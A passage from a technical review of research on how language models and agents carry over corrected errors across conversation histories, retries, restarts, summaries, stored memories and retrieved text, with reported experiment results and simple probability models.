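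In a further test, Shnaidman kept the whole history and added a block of trusted evidence. Accuracy rose to 92.9%, from 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and the models chose the user's wrong option in 4.3% of cases instead of 41.2%. So a model can answer correctly while the old text remains. However, Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmark's own answers. The models score far below 92.9% with no history, which means they were taking the answers from the evidence. As in Tran's experiments, supplying the right answer worked much better than withdrawing the wrong one, but it also gave the models information they often lacked.

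The single-letter answer format also put the verbal corrections at a disadvantage, because models told to "internally verify" could not write out their reasoning. Written reasoning helped in experiments by Park and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues, so a reasoning model given the same retraction might do much better. The seven models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and Shnaidman reports that exploratory tests with open-ended answers gave weaker and less consistent effects.

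The system reset comes closest to a process debriefing. It warned the models that earlier messages "may contain incorrect pressure toward an answer" and told them to ignore unsupported claims. It did not explain that their own replies had gone along with the pressure, or that those replies might affect the next one. The result of 2 out of 14 therefore suggests that warnings do not work well, but it does not show whether a fuller debriefing would.

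Those replies create another problem, which Shnaidman acknowledges. By the time of the correction, the history contained the user's claims and several answers from the model, which had often chosen the wrong option, so deleting the history removed both. An experimenter could separate their effects by keeping the user's messages and blanking out the model's replies.

### Showing or hiding a model's first answer

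Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did something close to this with a model's own answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. In one condition the model could see its first answer. In the other, "xx" stood in its place. The second message also reported the choice of another language model and how accurate that model was, or hid that choice too. (The other model was invented.)

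Across all these conditions, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when that answer was visible and it received no advice. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are noise, because the model sampled its answers and would sometimes pick differently a second time. Sampling noise can't explain the effect on confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from the probabilities of the two options. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been.

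The researchers also worked out how far advice ought to move the model. If it has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, then by Bayes' rule

new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden from it, it overreacted to objections. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the formula allows and ended 0.300 too low on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence ended 0.086 too high. Hiding the answer removed Gemma's bias toward keeping it, which had offset the overreaction, so in this case Gemma was further from the ideal when it saw less of its own history.

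| Model | Changed its answer after opposing advice: hidden | Visible | Rise in confidence from seeing its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – |

Seeing its own answer strongly affected o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so written reasoning did not remove the effect in that model. GPT-4o accepted almost any objection, so seeing its answer could not make much difference.

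To test whether the models were only copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and presented the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it must have been using the question again. The model seems to treat a visible answer more as evidence than as text to copy, and can overrule it when the task is easy.

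When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases with it visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a drive for self-consistency. Authorship mattered little in Silver and colleagues' experiment, but the two results may be compatible. Gemma's prompt explicitly attributed the answer to another model of unknown accuracy, which is a reason to give it less weight. In Silver's experiment, the model continued the altered text as its own reply, whoever had written it.

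This makes it likely that the models' own replies contributed to the residual influence Shnaidman found. It also suggests a simple correction, which is to leave the reply in place but attribute it to someone else. None of these experiments tested this on a false claim.

### Leaving out the assistant's replies

If a model's own words can mislead it, software could remove them from its context. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026; not the Huang who wrote the 2023 study of self-correction) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations between people and chatbots. They regenerated replies with Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2, using either the full history or one of four reduced versions, and had GPT-5 judge which reply was better.

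One-sentence summaries of the assistant's earlier replies worked best. With them, three of the four models replied about as well as they did with the full history, or better. The same was true when the models saw only the latest exchange. Keeping the user's messages but removing every reply lowered quality somewhat in most models. Deleting everything before the current message clearly lowered it in all four, even though 36.4% of messages in the middle of a conversation needed no history.

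The main comparison used the replies from the original conversations, so the models were mostly reading another system's words. When the researchers gave each model its own replies instead, removing those replies often did no harm. Removing them also recovered part of the accuracy that models lose when they receive a school math problem in pieces, as in the experiments of Laban and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to search GPT-5.2's replies for material wrongly carried over from earlier ones. It flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). In one conversation, a user asked for code that used the UMAP method, then asked for t-SNE instead. The new code kept a distance setting that belonged to UMAP.

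The researchers then took 96 of the flagged turns, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated each turn again. The problem disappeared in all 96, which is evidence against length as the cause. However, a result near 100% was expected because removing the old replies left nothing to carry over. Some flagged turns might also have come out clean if regenerated with the original history, but the researchers did not report that comparison. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler as if it had written it, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

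These conversations contained few explicit retractions, and a judge's preference does not measure residual influence. But the study does show a drawback of removing text, which is that in ordinary use, text with errors in it often also contains things the user still needs.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

To delete less text, a system has to identify which text to delete. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces a method for this called Loci. It keeps a list of everything the user might want and a record of what the assistant concluded from each exchange. When the user rejects a proposal, at least one of those conclusions may be wrong, but the rejection doesn't show which.

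As an invented example, suppose the user is thinking of a bat in a guessing game. The assistant has correctly recorded that the animal flies and is active at night, but through a misunderstanding it has also recorded that the animal isn't a mammal. It guesses an owl, and the user says no. Loci assigns each record a 0.9 probability of being right, so it multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.9 for every record the candidate fits and by 0.1 for every record it contradicts.

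| Remaining candidate | Records it contradicts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | Not a mammal | 0.081 |
| Eagle | Active at night | 0.081 |
| Hedgehog | Flies; not a mammal | 0.009 |
| Dog | All three | 0.001 |

A record's score is the share of the total weight held by candidates that contradict it. For "not a mammal", that is (0.081 + 0.009 + 0.001) / 0.172, or 0.53. "Active at night" scores 0.48 and "flies" 0.06. Loci keeps records with low scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and deletes those with high scores without asking.

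Morosini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B play games like this with freely worded questions and counted the extra turns needed after a first wrong guess. Starting over took 41.84 turns on average. Checking every record with the user, latest first, took 20.17 turns. Loci took 11.97 turns when it always asked, 11.10 when it always deleted, and 8.14 when it chose between the two.

Restarting did so badly because the assistant was as likely to misunderstand the second time, and restarting discarded everything it had got right. In a version with planted misunderstandings, a restart took 16 turns when one exchange in ten could go wrong and 122 when half could, while Loci took 6 and 15. Loci's advantage nearly disappeared on a set of booking requests, where a restart took 3.17 turns and Loci 2.63. There, the assistant could ask directly for any detail it had lost, so losing one did little harm, and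 deleting without asking took the fewest turns of any policy.

The researchers also asked Llama to rank its own conclusions by how likely they were to need repair. Loci's ranking led to 41.1% fewer extra turns than Llama's. This fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at spotting their own errors, although results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for stronger ones.

Loci depends on a complete list of possible answers and a user who always confirms or denies correctly, and few conversations have either. It also edits a separate record of conclusions, so the turn counts measure how quickly the assistant reaches the right answer and are weak evidence of how a sentence left in the transcript keeps affecting a model.

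### Deleting one turn or starting again

A complete reset removes the error and everything the model built on it, without anyone having to find them. Selective removal keeps the useful text but can miss traces of the error. In the ferry example, deleting the sentence about Sundays would leave the Monday return and the extra hotel night in the context, and a model could infer from them that Sunday wouldn't work. Cheng and colleagues' filtering of wrong drafts also had mixed results.

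Whether it is better to restart or to check for mistakes depends largely on how much work it takes to rebuild the context. If the traveller has answered ten questions about dates, budget and food, a restart means answering all ten again. Checking the most likely mistakes might take two questions, with a 20% chance of missing the real one and having to restart anyway, so the expected total is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 questions. If the traveller can instead put the whole request into one message, a restart takes only that message and is the better choice. These numbers are invented, but the booking requests and the guessing games do differ in how much work a restart takes.

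The traveller also has an advantage over the players in those games, because the message "the ferry does run on Sundays" identifies the false claim. The remaining task is to find the later text that depends on that claim. Loci's scores don't help with this, because they rank conclusions by how well they fit the user's goal and don't record which conclusion led to which.

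## Evidence from agents that retry, restart or carry summaries forward

In most of the conversations described so far, a user noticed the error and corrected it. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a booking system. It runs into its own errors, often with nobody watching. The software around the model, known as a harness, determines what happens to the record of each failure.

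### How a failed action enters the context

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the rule that almost every harness follows as

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here C(t) is the context at step t, a(t) is the action the model wrote, o(t) is the tool's response, and ⊕ means appending. If an agent tries to book a ferry with a badly formatted date, the faulty request and the resulting error message both stay in its context. The error message is a verbal correction, although it comes from the tool rather than a person.

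After an error, the agent can retry with everything still in its context. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) surveyed the features available for this in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. Google's agent kit retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance to reflect on the error. OpenAI's agent kit turns the tool's error into a message to the model, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers add text after a failed call. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these features.

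Other features remove text from the context. The one described in Anthropic's *Context editing* replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text but keeps the calls by default, so a failed call can remain after the error message that explained it is gone. In compaction, a summary replaces the older part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes this summary itself, and a smaller context helps because response quality falls as a conversation grows. OpenAI offers compaction that starts when the conversation reaches a set length.

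Users can also restart. In Claude Code, one command returns to an earlier message and removes everything after it, and another clears the whole conversation. *Claude Code Tips and Best Practices*, a personal blog, advises clearing the conversation after two failed corrections and writing a better first prompt that uses what the user has learned. It also suggests giving open-ended exploration to subagents, which are separate instances of the model with their own contexts. By contrast, Woo and colleagues cite Yichao Ji of the agent company Manus, who favours keeping failed actions in the context because he thinks this makes the model less likely to repeat them.

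### A model of retrying

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives the argument for restarting a mathematical form. Suppose a task takes T steps and all of them must succeed. If each step fails with probability ε₀, independently of the others, the first attempt succeeds with probability

p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ

A failed attempt stays in the context and raises the error rate per step to ε₁, so every later attempt succeeds with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ.

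The agent fails K times in a row only if the first attempt fails and the K − 1 later ones fail too, which has probability (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹. The probability of success within K attempts is one minus this, or

P(retry) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

If the harness empties the context before every attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and

P(restart) = 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

Subtracting the first from the second gives the benefit of restarting:

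P(restart) − P(retry) = (1 − p₀)[(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹ − (1 − p₀)ᴷ⁻¹]

When p₁ is smaller than p₀, 1 − p₁ is larger than 1 − p₀, so the difference is positive for any K of 2 or more, and restarting is always better under the model's assumptions. Yang's published proof reverses an inequality, but this result is correct.

Yang applied the model to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With p₀ = 0.761, p₁ = 0.113 and K = 3, the retry formula gives 0.812. Three independent attempts would give 0.986.

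### Why the fit is weak evidence

The match with 0.812 is guaranteed. Yang had no separate measurement of p₁ and solved the formula for the value that produces 0.812:

p₁ = 1 − √[(1 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.761)] = 0.113

Yang fits one unknown to one number, which is nearly always possible. Yang also reports that the failed attempt made errors at each step 7.1 times as likely, but that figure assumes eight steps per task. With one step, the same data would give 3.7. Yang takes Verdent's phrase "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" to mean that failed attempts stayed in the context, but the phrase does not mention context.

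A more ordinary explanation is that the tasks left to retry are the harder ones. Yang's comparison data show that this effect can be large. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started each attempt afresh, so a failed attempt could not have affected the next one. If their attempts had been independent, USEagent would have solved 86.7% of its tasks within five attempts and OpenHands 79.0%, but they solved only 49.5% and 44.1%. Applying the retry formula to USEagent's results gives a success rate of 33.2% on the first attempt and about 7% on later ones, which would look like severe contamination even though there was none.

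An invented set of tasks can reproduce Verdent's figures in the same way. Here every attempt is fresh and only the difficulty varies.

| Share of tasks | Chance of success on any attempt | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 100% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 16% | 25% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| 12% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tasks | – | 76.0% | 81.3% |

In this example, 24% of the tasks remain after the first attempt. Half of these are impossible, and the agent has a 25% chance of solving each of the others, so its second attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time. This is close to Yang's 11.3%, even though the failed first attempt has no effect on the second in this example.

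The useful comparison is therefore between a fresh attempt and a continued one on the same failed tasks, and Yang's data do not include it. Even if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed, it may take longer. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with a constant probability q, the expected time to a success is t/q minutes. Suppose a coding agent that starts again has to reread the project, takes 12 minutes per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while one that continues takes 4 minutes per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. Restarting would then take 40 minutes on average to reach a success, and continuing would take 20.

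### When a restart repeats the failure

Gumaan measured directly what a record of failure does to the next action, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure compares the log-probability of a failed call, a×, before and after the harness records the call and its error message, o×:

G = log π(a× | C) − log π(a× | C ⊕ (a×, o×))

G was negative in every model, both with simulated office tools and in program repair. This means that models became more likely to repeat a failed call after reading the error message, when they should have become less likely to. On average, the odds of each token of the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8. When the model could choose only among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

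To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. The call's text alone produced 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call did not help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt entirely led to the most repetition, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the standard record, and did not change how many tasks the models completed. These agents always chose the most likely next token, so the same context produced the same mistake. Tran's fresh chats failed for a similar reason. Random sampling would make identical repeats less certain, but the more general remedy is to change the context without including the failed action. A restart does this only if the first prompt is improved.

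The rise in repetition may be largely limited to very small models. Woo and colleagues calculated the same measure, per token, for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The measure averaged +0.45 in their smaller group and +0.52 in the larger one, so the record usually made repetition less likely, as intended, though it made repetition more likely in about 12% of cases. The two studies used different tasks, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

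### What a reset can lose

The right response to a failed tool call depends on why it failed. An agent should repeat the call if the connection dropped, but stop and tell the user if it was denied access. Woo and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in 60 invented scenarios. In some versions, they left the error in the tool's output. In others, they deleted the failed call and its result and described them in a note at the end of the user's request. Some of these notes also contained guidance, such as "This cannot be fixed by retrying or by changing the arguments."

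| Model | Repeated after a temporary error: exchange kept | Exchange replaced by a note | Stopped after a permanent error: exchange kept | Exchange replaced by a note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
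| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these models gave up too easily on temporary errors when the failed exchange stayed in their context. Replacing the exchange with a note fixed that, but two of the models then kept trying when access was impossible, until the guidance included an instruction to stop. Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped under any of these conditions.

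A second study tested 13 open models, including a larger Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B. This model stopped after 95% of permanent errors when the researchers left the conversation unchanged. When they replaced the exchange with a note and guidance, it stopped in only 2% of cases and otherwise kept calling tools. When they kept the exchange and added the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

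Follow-up tests suggest that Llama-3.1-8B had relied on the record of its own failures, which the deletion removed, as a signal to stop, and that a description of those failures did not replace it. Even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not stop the model in any of 60 cases. With two of its own failed exchanges in the context, it stopped in 41 cases, and with three it stopped in 58. When a new user message followed a single failed exchange, it stopped in 59.

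This particular loss seems specific to some models. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, keeping the exchange rather than deleting it changed the pooled results by 0.2 percentage points or less. Histories from real coding sessions gave more mixed results. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right next action in 57.8% of cases with the exchange kept and 45.6% with it deleted, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be chance. If a response that adds other calls to the right one counts as wrong, the 27B model's gap shrinks to 6.7 points, which could also be chance. All these models chose the most likely token at each step, and none was among the strongest systems of late 2026.

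Clearing the context also doesn't undo an agent's changes to the outside world, as Pakhomov and colleagues note in their paper's title. A restarted coding agent may find files half edited by its previous attempt, with no record of who changed them or why. Woo and colleagues warn that repeating a call can duplicate its effect, such as making a payment twice. An agent with no record of its first attempt has less reason to check whether the call already went through.

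### Recoveries that help some runs and harm others

A recovery step can ruin a run that was going well, and an average success rate does not reveal these cases. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, counted them by splitting a run into two branches and applying the recovery step in only one. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that it controls through text. At one point in each run, the researchers showed it an outdated observation from two actions earlier. The recovery step, called a refresh, makes the agent look around again and adds the new observation to the context. The outdated observation stays there too, so a refresh is a correction rather than a reset.

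Across 106 tasks where the original observation was outdated, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. This net gain of 6.6 percentage points could be chance. A second set of 100 tasks showed a gain of 4.0 points. When the original observation was correct, the refresh turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures.

Refreshing sometimes helped even when the agent did not see the new information. In a smaller set of tasks, where the refresh came four actions after the outdated observation, a full refresh rescued ten runs. A version that looked around but hid the result from the agent rescued eight of those ten. Asking the agent to rethink its plan without looking made little difference overall. The extra step may have changed the context enough to move the agent off its earlier course, though the experiment does not establish this.

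Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to predict when a refresh would help. On new tasks, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It never intervened when the observation was correct. The same branching method could test restarts by having one copy of an agent continue after a failure while another starts again. Yang's data lack this comparison.

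### How an error survives compaction

Compaction shortens the text of a failure but may keep what the model concluded from it. Liatrio Labs' *context management*, a training guide for programmers, warns that the summarising model "doesn't know which parts were mistakes" and condenses wrong conclusions along with everything else. The guide gives no measurements. Shnaidman's neutral summaries mostly removed the error, but they were not written by a model.

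In the ferry conversation, a good summary would record that the ferry runs on Sundays and that the traveller wants to return then. A bad one might record "returning Monday, extra hotel night booked" and leave out both the false claim and its correction. It would preserve the plan based on the false claim, and would be harder to correct than the original conversation because nothing in it would show why the traveller was returning on Monday. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted result, so a developer cannot check for such mistakes by reading it.

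Handing the task to a new instance carries the same risk if the old instance writes the instructions. The new instance starts without the failed attempts, but it also lacks the evidence it would need to question the instructions.

Clearing the conversation does not always produce a fresh-context reset, in which the context holds only the task. *Stop blowing your context window*, a guide to Claude Code, explains that the clear command keeps project instructions and memory. If the agent has saved a wrong conclusion in either place, the next session starts with that error in its context.

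### Memories that are no longer true

Many assistants store facts about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a stored fact has gone out of date. In one case, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The researchers then ask whether the user still cycles to work, request a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", or ask for help planning this week's commute. The benchmark has 400 such cases, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

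In half the cases, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, it concerns something else that affects the old fact, as with the broken leg. The table shows the share of correct answers. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems added to GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question: same fact | Direct question: related fact | Outdated premise: same fact | Outdated premise: related fact | Ordinary request: same fact | Ordinary request: related fact | Overall |
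|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| With LightMem | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| With CUPMEM | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

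Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but did much worse when the user's question took that fact for granted. Recognising that a fact has changed therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will stop using it, as with the corrections to code in the study by Lin and colleagues.

When the new remark arrived, LightMem retrieved the old fact from memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of the retrieved memories for updating, so both versions stayed in storage. When the researchers later asked a direct question, the old version came first in the search results 88.2% of the time and the new one 5.2%.

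Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM to settle the conflict when the new remark arrives. It looks for stored facts that the remark might affect, including indirectly, and marks each as current, outdated or uncertain. The model then answers only from the memories CUPMEM allows. This resembles Doyle's truth maintenance system, except that a language model judges which facts depend on which. CUPMEM greatly improved answers to questions with outdated premises, but on ordinary requests it still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

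These scores are weak evidence about explicit retraction, because the old facts had once been true and, by design, nobody told the model that they had changed. A user who said "I no longer cycle" would make the task much easier. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful assistant might suspect that the user is on holiday and ask.

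### Errors that come back in retrieved text

An error can also leave the conversation and return as a source. Liu (*When Generated Information Returns*, 2026) had four models (Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) write short news articles over five rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. One of the 12 false claims was that a 2015 NASA briefing took place in Houston, when it was in Washington. From the third round on, one group of writers received articles from the previous round among its sources, while a comparison group received outside accounts instead.

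In the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles were reused as sources, compared with 85 of 96 in the comparison group, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.5). Fewer articles endorsed the claim, 14 compared with 22, though that difference could be chance. Many articles instead attributed the claim to other people, which still passed every detail of it to the next writer.

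Whether such a mention counts as a failure depends on the measure. *PACMI (2026)*, a paper on invalidating outdated memories, counts a memory as reused only if the answer relies on it or presents it as current, not if the answer mentions it for contrast. Many of Liu's articles would pass by that standard. However, Shnaidman found that even a neutral remark about a wrong option made models more likely to choose it, which is a reason for caution.

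Liu also tried removing the false detail from the returning articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", but this made almost no difference. In two rounds of testing, the complete claim appeared without a rejection in 35 and 36 of 48 new articles when the detail stayed, and in 36 both times when Liu removed it. One of the new articles again reported that most posts placed the event in Houston. The writers could recover the detail from the outside accounts, which still contained the city's name, and about three quarters of which gave the false version.
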